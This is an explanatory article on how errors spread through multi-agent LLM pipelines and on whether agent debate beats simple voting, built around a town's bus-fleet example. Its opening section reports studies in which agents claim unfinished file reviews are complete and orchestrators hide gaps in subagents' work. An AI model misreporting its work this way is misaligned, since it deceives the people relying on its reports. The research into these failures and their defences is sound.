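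Agents often fail to disclose that their work is incomplete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates do not apply to all work. Reviews that wrongly claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for reviews that had opened every file.

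In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of workers. Requiring workers increased the share of reviews that covered every file, but when a review with workers was still incomplete, the final response hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They also quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

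A template can make it easier to disclose a gap. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) has its synthesis agents separate resolved findings from those still unresolved after every available route has been tried, and it keeps the partial evidence for the unresolved ones. The final template also checks that the answer covers every field the user requested. The town would need another label for the grid study, because a worker that ran out of time has not tried every route. A fallback output, like the one Google recommends for join nodes, could carry that label to the synthesis agent.

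## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

A single worker introduced the brochure's figure of a 5% loss of range into the town's pipeline, and the size of the fleet, the budget and the recommendation were then based on it. Researchers study such errors in traces, the recorded messages and actions of a run. They also plant false claims in working systems and record which agents adopt them.

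### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a taxonomy of failures called MAST from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Six experts read 150 traces without fixed categories and described what had gone wrong. Annotators then labelled the same traces separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model, tested against the human labels, then applied the 14 types to more than 1,600 traces. The last column gives each type's share of all the failures found:

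| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (about 44%) | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (about 32%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
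| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Checking (about 24%) | Checks wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

Several of the most common types of failure, such as repeating steps or disobeying the task, can also occur in a single agent. Withheld information accounts for under 1% of failures, which seems low given how many findings disappear between agents. One likely reason is that annotators can label information as withheld only if they notice that one agent had it and another needed it. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o-generation models, so the shares may differ for current models.

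The kinds of failure also depend on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST systems share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own private context, failures that depend on a shared process, such as restarting the conversation, do not arise. Other failures appear instead. For example, the agents may not discover that one of them has the ability the task needs.

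A failure can be common without ruining the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to investigating agents and compares failed runs with successful ones. The largest difference was in wrong checks. With Gemini 3 Flash, they occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, they occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

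*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The pipeline gave a confident probability anyway. This failure would fall under "inadequate checking" in MAST, but that label does not indicate how far an error travelled or how likely it was to reach the answer.

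### How small error rates add up

Suppose the town's report has five parts, each with a 5% chance of containing an error, and an error in one part makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. All five parts are correct with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so 22.6% of such reports contain at least one error. For *n* parts with error rate *p*:

*P*(flawed report) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a checker finds and corrects four errors in five, the error rate of each part falls from 5% to 1%, and only 4.9% of five-part reports are flawed. With twenty parts, 64.2% of reports are flawed without the checker and 18.2% with it. These figures assume that the checker never makes a correct part wrong.

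However, errors are often not independent, because agents may run on the same model or read the same source. In the extreme case, only 5% of reports contain errors, but all five parts of those reports are wrong.

A checker can have the same blind spots as the agents it checks. Suppose half of the errors come from a misreading that the checker shares, so it misses all of them but still catches four in five of the rest. Each part then has a 3% error rate after checking (2.5% from the shared misreading and 0.5% from other errors), and 14.1% of the five-part reports are flawed, nearly three times as many as with an independent checker.

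In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of an error in material shared by all the agents that read the task with that of an error in one agent's input. They tested three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents, using six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a vote and a debate. Averaged over the six arrangements, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

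It would therefore be much more dangerous for the town if the orchestrator copied the brochure's 5% into every brief than if one worker found it. With that figure in its brief, the winter-range worker might treat 5% as the expected result and look less hard for measurements.

### A model of spreading errors

An error can also start with one agent and reach the others through their messages. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this much like the spread of an infection, following one false claim through the group. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, so the cost worker has adopted the 5% even if its budget never mentions winter.

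Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*. The chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in a round is β. The chance that an agent drops the claim in a round, for example after checking it, is γ. Then

```
s_i(t+1) = (1 − γ) · s_i(t)  +  (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · s_j(t))]
```

where the product Π covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and adopts it now. With β = 0.08, an agent that reads one agent holding the claim has an 8% chance of adopting it. If it reads two, the chance is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%.

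While few agents hold the claim, the formula is nearly linear, and each round multiplies the spread by about 1 − γ + βρ(*A*). Here *A* is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(*A*) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the connections multiply an influence per round if it keeps circulating. The claim grows early on when

βρ(*A*) > γ

In a full mesh of five agents, each one reads the other four, so ρ = 4. In a two-way star, a central agent exchanges messages with four others that have no contact with one another. An influence from the centre reaches four agents in one round, and all four return it in the next. That is a factor of 4 over two rounds, or 2 per round, so ρ = 2. With β = 0.08 and γ = 0.2:

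| Connections | ρ | βρ | Factor per round | Early trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.32 | 1.12 | Grows |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.16 | 0.96 | Shrinks |

With these values, the full formula for the mesh predicts that the claim spreads until about 35% of agents hold it. At that point, agents drop it as fast as others adopt it.

The claim can still spread at first in the star. If it starts with the central agent, the expected number of agents that hold it rises from 1 to about 1.14 over the first two rounds before it falls. The threshold describes behavior over many rounds, but a research pipeline may stop after two.

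### Why a chain needs a different calculation

In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero because no message returns to an agent that has already sent it. So ρ never crosses the threshold, even if every agent believes everything it receives. But the claim can still travel from the first agent to the last, which writes the answer.

Xie and colleagues report the threshold only for stars and meshes. For chains, they calculate the full formula round by round. To fit β and γ, they planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and recorded which outputs contained it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each pattern:

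| Connections | β | γ | Agents reached by round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

If β = 0.92 is the chance that a claim passes one handoff, and the claim gets only one chance at each of four handoffs, it reaches the end of the chain about 72% of the time (0.92⁴). This estimate is rough because the fitting procedure starts every modeled agent with the same probability of holding the codeword, while in a real chain the first agent has it before the last. Agents also have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, but they might have reason to reject a false claim.

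If the town's pipeline runs only once, it has no loop, because nothing returns to the workers. How far the brochure's figure spreads then depends on how likely it is to survive each handoff. If the lead agent starts a second round with the same workers and includes the first round's findings in their briefs, the arrangement becomes a two-way star, and the figure can return to the worker that supplied it.

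Xie and colleagues then planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used frameworks. By the end, it had reached every agent in five of them and an average of 89.2% in the sixth, although some of these teams included a reviewer. In the two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, the spread depended heavily on where the notice started. It reached the whole group when it started with the central agent, but when it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

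These rates probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was part of an agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When the researchers put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting, although the rate was 46.7% for one combination of framework and task. An error in a worker's report is more like this claim, unless the orchestrator copies it into a brief.

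### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

The infection model uses the same β for every agent, although one agent may question a strange figure that another simply repeats. Yu and colleagues measure each agent's response separately. Their model, called REPA, compares two runs of the same task, one with a planted error and one without. A judging model scores how much each agent's input and output changed on four counts: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), faithfulness to sources, and relevance. For each agent, REPA then estimates two sets of coefficients:

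```
change in input   =  A · (changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs)
change in output  =  M · (change in input)
```

*A* describes how errors reach the agent, and *M* describes what the agent does with them. REPA calculates the effect on the final answer by following the handoffs in order. Suppose REPA uses a single count, and the brochure changes the cost worker's input by 0.4. If the worker passes on 0.9 of any change and the synthesis agent passes on 0.5, the answer changes by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the error also reaches the synthesis agent by another route, REPA adds the effect of that route.

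On new questions, REPA ranked conditions by how strongly they responded to errors, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones. A method that predicted the final change directly from the planted error, without modelling the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It can therefore help a developer choose between designs, but it does not reliably estimate the damage. It also predicts how much the content changes, not the chance of a wrong answer.

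Yu and colleagues also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions with supporting evidence, to test such predictions on ten sets of tasks. Three sets require facts from several documents, and the other seven cover subjects such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

The measurements can also show where extra evidence would help most. When the system gave retrieved documents to one agent chosen by REPA, accuracy averaged 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and the system used 16% more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used many more tokens than giving them to one. Accuracy was then clearly higher with one of the three models, slightly higher with another, and slightly lower with the third.

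### Errors that change form and opinions that harden

An error rarely stays in the words in which it first appeared. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 errors in a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. They describe how a false number becomes a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally an approved conclusion. In the town's case, the sequence might be:

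```
raw fact:      "Range falls by 5% in winter."
calculation:   "The town needs 40 buses."
narrative:     "The plan fits within the transport budget."
conclusion:    "We recommend replacing the fleet."
```

The last two lines contain no range figure for a checker to compare with the operator's measurements. In the experiment, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth.

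Repeated discussion can also make false claims more common. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's previous answers. Without protection, the amplification factor was 1.34, where a value above 1 means that false claims increased. It was 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. The 17.2-fold amplification of errors reported elsewhere for independent agents compares a team with a single agent, so it is not comparable with these factors.

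Jamshidi then added a defence that gives less weight to unreliable agents, checks claims against outside sources and can isolate an agent. The amplification factor fell to 1.08, and the share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. Because the defence combines several measures, these results do not show how much each measure contributed.

Opinions can grow stronger along a chain even when no agent adds a false fact. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test for discrimination, so that agents had to choose among three people who differed in age, gender and race. Each of four agents in sequence read the scenario and all earlier agents' reasoning, then gave each person a probability. A shift from 60%, 20% and 20% to 70%, 20% and 10%, for example, counted as amplification.

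The probabilities became more unequal along the chain in all eight models, including GPT-4o and other older ones. Giving the agents different professions or tasks did not stop this. For some models, an agent told to reflect on the earlier answers reduced the inequality, but it rose again with the next agent. Adding more connections between agents did not help either, and the inequality rose especially steeply when a fully connected group repeated its discussion several times.

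The measure counts any departure from equal probabilities as bias, so it would also rise if the agents became more confident in a choice they had good reasons for. But the researchers also found consistent preferences for certain groups, including younger people and women. The same process could affect the town. If the first agent slightly favours electric buses, the second may read this as a finding, and the fourth may recommend them firmly without any new evidence.

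### Checking at every step

Errors become harder to recognize as they change form, so it helps to check for them early. Singh and Pawar compared checks at every handoff with a single check at the end, using the same verification tools. With one final check, 58.4% of the planted errors survived, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. With a check at each handoff, 16.2% survived. Three checks use more resources than one. For a developer who can run only one, Singh and Pawar estimate that the best place is the first handoff, where 75.4% of errors can still be caught.

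A check also has to be able to stop a message. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits every message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns claims that contradict them to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it checks the remaining claims against outside sources or marks them as uncertain and passes them on.

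The researchers tested it with planted errors, most of them worded to sound authoritative:

| Protection | Final outputs free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 |
| Filter, strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 |

In a separate test, the filter detected errors but did not block or return them, so the next agent could ignore its warnings. The warnings helped very little, with only 3.1% of outputs free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection.

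Instead of using a checker, a system can have several agents attempt the same step and vote. The best-known demonstration is MAKER, from Meyerson and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves one disc at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move makes it fail.

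MAKER divides the puzzle into single moves. For each one, a model receives the current position and the strategy, and proposes the next move. The system keeps asking for proposals until one move leads every alternative by *k* votes. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these often accompany errors. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

The effect of such voting is easy to calculate if each proposal is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all wrong proposals name the same move. The chance that the right move wins is

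*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If a model is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Lead required, *k* | Expected wrong moves in the whole task | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 107 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each additional vote in the required lead divides the number of errors by about 100. If the parts of the five-part report could be treated like moves in a puzzle, requiring a three-vote lead would cut the error rate per part from 5% to about 0.015%, and the share of flawed reports from 22.6% to 0.07%.

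Agents that write prose usually can't vote on their answers, because a program can count votes only if it can match identical answers. It can easily match two proposals to move a disc from the first peg to the third in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but not two paragraphs about an electric car's winter range that agree in different words. The orchestrator could ask several workers for a single figure and let them vote on that, but it would still have to make sure that the figures refer to the same temperature and type of heating.

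A developer can also define the puzzle's steps in advance, and each step depends only on the current position, whereas in research the best next search depends on what the agent has just found. Voting could work well for the fleet calculation, which is ordinary arithmetic once the range is known, although a code tool would be cheaper.

Voting also fails when the agents tend to make the same mistake. If the brochure appears at the top of every search, three workers may all return 5%, and that figure wins unanimously. When each attempt has only a 40% chance of giving the right answer and the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the right answer's chance of winning to 23%. More votes would make the wrong answer even more likely to win.

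### Finding the agent responsible

After a failed run, the developer has to find out which agent to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues studied whether a language model can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method identified the agent 53.5% of the time, but the step only 14.2% of the time.

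The town's report shows why the question is hard even for a person. The orchestrator let the cost worker start before anyone had established the winter range. The cost worker then trusted a brochure, and the synthesis agent overlooked the contradiction. Correcting any one of these mistakes might have saved the budget. By the benchmark's definition, the orchestrator is responsible because its mistake came first, but the developer might find it easier to change the synthesis agent's instructions.

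An agent whose output looks bad may also have inherited the problem. Yu and colleagues use REPA to separate the two. They compare each agent's performance with that in a reference run, then subtract the decline that its sources would explain:

unexplained decline = own decline − Σ (weight of each source × that source's decline)

Suppose the cost worker's performance falls by 0.5 and the synthesis agent's by 0.6. If the synthesis agent's performance normally falls by 90% as much as the cost worker's, the cost worker's decline explains 0.45 of the synthesis agent's decline and leaves 0.15 unexplained. REPA therefore selects the cost worker, because its entire decline of 0.5 is unexplained. A developer who looked only for the largest decline would choose the synthesis agent.

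To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled one known agent in each system. REPA located it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only each agent's own change. The false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 5%. In a related experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, they disabled the functions of selected agents and let each method restore at most one agent's original instructions. Repairs guided by REPA raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged systems' 32%.

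The 77% is not directly comparable with the 53.5% on Who&When, because REPA has a reference run of the same task and a fault that the researchers created by switching off an agent. A developer with a real failure often has only the log, and the fault may lie in several agents at once. If the system recorded the evidence for each claim, as Rasheed and colleagues propose, the developer could trace the figure of 40 buses back to the brochure without asking a model to guess which agent was at fault.

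## Do agents that discuss their answers do better than a simple vote?

The agents in MAKER voted on each move without seeing one another's proposals. Peer debate adds a discussion before the vote, so an agent can point out a mistake or adopt a better answer. This uses more tokens because every agent has to read what the others wrote. The extra tokens are worthwhile only if the discussion leads to better answers than an immediate vote would have.

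### The original peer debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave several copies of ChatGPT the same question and let them revise their answers:

```
round 1:   each agent answers alone
round 2:   each agent reads the others' answers and revises its own
round 3:   the same again, with the revised answers
result:    the answer that most agents now give
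```

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counted 225 gems in total and the other counted 595, which is correct. After reading the other agent's solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and arrived at 560. It accepted 595 in the third round.

Most of the experiments used three agents:

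| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Three agents vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Three agents debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

In some cases all the agents were wrong at first and still reached the right answer, which a vote on their first answers could not do. But the debate used at least twice as many model calls as the vote, so extra computation may explain part of its lead. In school mathematics the debate led by only four points, about as large as the uncertainty in each score.

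### Why voting works, and when it doesn't

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 90.1%. If the agents always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no matter how many there are.

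Language models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

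effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ)

Kohli measured a correlation of φ = 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some questions are ambiguous, but question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from 94%.

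*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that pairs often give the same wrong answer, especially when both models are accurate. Using more accurate models therefore doesn't necessarily make a vote better at correcting errors.

A vote can only select an answer that some model gave, so it fails when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). No voting rule could therefore exceed 94.8% on this set. On each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right, but when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. The town's question about buses is also open-ended, so a vote on it offers less protection against a shared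 mistake than multiple-choice results would suggest.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

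If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. This rises to 4.2% with ρ = 0.36, the average correlation within model families, and to 3.3% with ρ = 0.26, the average across families. The researchers measured these correlations by reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim in 8.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the judgments, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A developer may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from a more different one.

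### Comparing a debate with its own first vote

Every peer debate starts with independent answers, so researchers can count the votes before the discussion and again afterwards. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, did this with five agents on seven tasks: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, and predicting which of two replies people preferred. Average accuracy was:

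| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote scored higher than the debate, although the debate used more computation. The vote's lead varied by task. With Qwen, most of the debate's shortfall came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the five tasks without calculations, Qwen's debate averaged about 1.3 points more than the vote. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven tasks. In a smaller test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods scored almost the same.

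Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents change their minds. Suppose an agent's belief consists of ten tokens in an urn, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent draws one to decide its answer, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a matching token for each. On average three of the five are right, which makes nine right tokens out of fifteen, still 60%. If four are right, the share rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. Over many debates these changes cancel out, and the average stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

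The argument rests on three assumptions. Agents must pick answers at random in proportion to their beliefs. An agent's peers must on average be as likely to be right as the agent itself, as with copies of one model that all read one another. And every answer must carry the same weight, however good the reasoning behind it. A defender of debate would reject the last assumption, because the purpose of discussion is for sound arguments to persuade more than flawed ones. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts.

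Discussion that doesn't improve the average agent's accuracy can make a majority vote less accurate, because it makes the agents' answers more alike. Suppose three agents answer independently and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 78.4% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy doesn't change, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

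Choi and colleagues also tried freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%. This method requires already knowing the answers. A practical substitute, in which an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the majority, brought the two-round debate to about 76%, just below the plain vote.

### Agents that give up right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied these losses in groups of three agents. It combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B in ten line-ups and compared the vote's accuracy before and after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in all ten line-ups on common-sense questions, in seven on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge) and in four on school mathematics. In the worst case, accuracy on MMLU dropped from 40% to 28% in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral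 agents.

When agents changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would score points only for correct answers, but this didn't reliably reduce the harmful changes.

The balance also depends on how good the agents were to begin with. *PACE*, the study that set conditions for the data-processing argument, gives a simple formula for one round of discussion. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong:

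change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) · *a* − *p* · *b*

If discussion corrects a fraction *a* = 30% of wrong agents and misleads a fraction *b* = 10% of right ones, a group that starts at 60% accuracy gains six points because it has many wrong agents to correct, but a group that starts at 90% loses six. Discussion lowers accuracy whenever the starting accuracy *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 75% here. *PACE* simplifies by treating *a* and *b* as constant, whereas Wynn and colleagues found that an agent's resistance to changing its answer depends on how many others agree with it.

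Models that reason at length before answering are harder to mislead. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of its answers during debate, while other models of similar size changed 42% to 90%. Some right answers were still lost. On one test, the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell from 93% to 91%, even though debate raised the group's accuracy by four points.

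Current models also seem to hold firm on questions of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave 50 political and social questions to committees that included GPT-5.6 models. The agents' final choice matched their initial one in more than 92% of comparisons, but their tone followed their instructions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A heated transcript is therefore poor evidence that the agents reconsidered their answers. Because these questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the agents were right to hold firm.

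The final vote can also discard a right answer that one agent has defended throughout. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six tests. After two rounds, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). This share was lowest, at 14%, on a test of what pronouns refer to and highest, at 47%, on common-sense questions.

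Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy in the experiment by 19 percentage points. The researchers also let GPT-4o read the debates and overrule the majority. It recovered 70 correct answers that the majority had rejected, but it overturned 94 correct majorities.

A small statistical program did better. It used features such as how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning, who changed position, and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. It recovered 39 right answers and wrongly overturned nine, a net gain of 1.7 points over all the questions. The researchers used the same cases to set how readily it intervened and to score it, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

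### The same budget for both

Comparing a debate with a vote on its agents' first answers is unfair because the debate uses more tokens. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers and also read one another's work. According to a formula in *PACE*, such a debate uses about as many tokens as 19 independent answers if the answer makes up 80% of the tokens in an ordinary call. A fair comparison would let one model answer the question 19 times and take a vote.

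Much of the published evidence for multi-agent systems doesn't include a comparison with a simple vote. The *PACE* audit of nine studies includes 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and vote. In the paper's own test with Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

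The largest of these tests from 2026, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), covers 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine independent answers. On four tasks in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, a single agent averaged 80.4%, the debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The debate and the vote generated about the same amount of text, but counting the text the agents read, the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens.

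Agents in this experiment corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them (7.6% of cases versus 4.0%), unlike the agents that Wynn and colleagues studied. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. The debate still did no better than the vote, because extra independent answers also correct mistakes.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could mislead other researchers. Long debates sometimes filled the context window and left agents no room to write an answer, and the scoring program counted these missing answers as wrong. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. With larger windows, the difference was almost zero.

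A fixed token budget can also harm a debate before the context window is full, because tokens spent on reading can't be used for reasoning. Suppose each agent has 2,000 tokens, the question takes up 200 and each message from another agent takes up 300. In a group of five, an agent that reads the other four messages has 600 tokens left for reasoning, while an agent that only votes has 1,800. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) tested five open models under limits of this kind. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was clearly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with tight limits and almost vanished with generous ones.

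Some results favour debate over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate slightly beat voting on average when both had the same compute limit, although losses offset many of its wins. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Wunderlich and colleagues that found debate ahead when each agent had a separate context budget.

Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models already answer most questions in these tests correctly, so debate can't improve their scores much. The results therefore don't show whether frontier models would gain more from discussing harder problems.

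### What could make discussion worthwhile

Mixing different models is the most common proposal for improving debate. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. But a vote among the same mixed models scored 89.4%, slightly higher than the 88.4% for debate, averaged over 80 teams. The benefit came from having different models, and the discussion added nothing.

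Even for a vote, the models should be about equally good. Chen tested every trio from a set of 15 models. On a hard test, the trio's majority answer scored on average ten points below its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed trio beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

Another proposal is sparse communication, in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers. This saves tokens and keeps the agents more independent. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, average scores after two rounds differed from those with full discussion by less than one point, lower for Qwen and higher for Llama. Both models still scored below a simple vote. Sparse communication helped more where full discussion lowered scores the most. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 84% with sparse communication and 76% when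 every agent read all the others' answers.

Wynn and colleagues suggest giving more weight to agents that are confident or have relevant expertise. In principle, one agent that is right 90% of the time should outweigh two that are each right 60% of the time. Its odds of being right are 9 to 1, while the combined odds of the other two are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. This calculation requires accurate confidence figures and independent errors. Kohli tested a similar idea, weighting votes by each model's measured accuracy. Together with another established method, it recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

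Discussion is most likely to help when agents can check an argument instead of trusting it. In the chest example, anyone can verify that 35 fewer than 175 is 140. The program of He, Qiao and colleagues also worked best on mathematics. It overturned 11 majorities on school mathematics problems and was right every time, while on common-sense questions, where several answers can sound plausible, it was right three times out of five. But checkable arguments don't guarantee that debate beats a vote. In the tests of Ferreira and colleagues, voting did just as well as debate on school mathematics.

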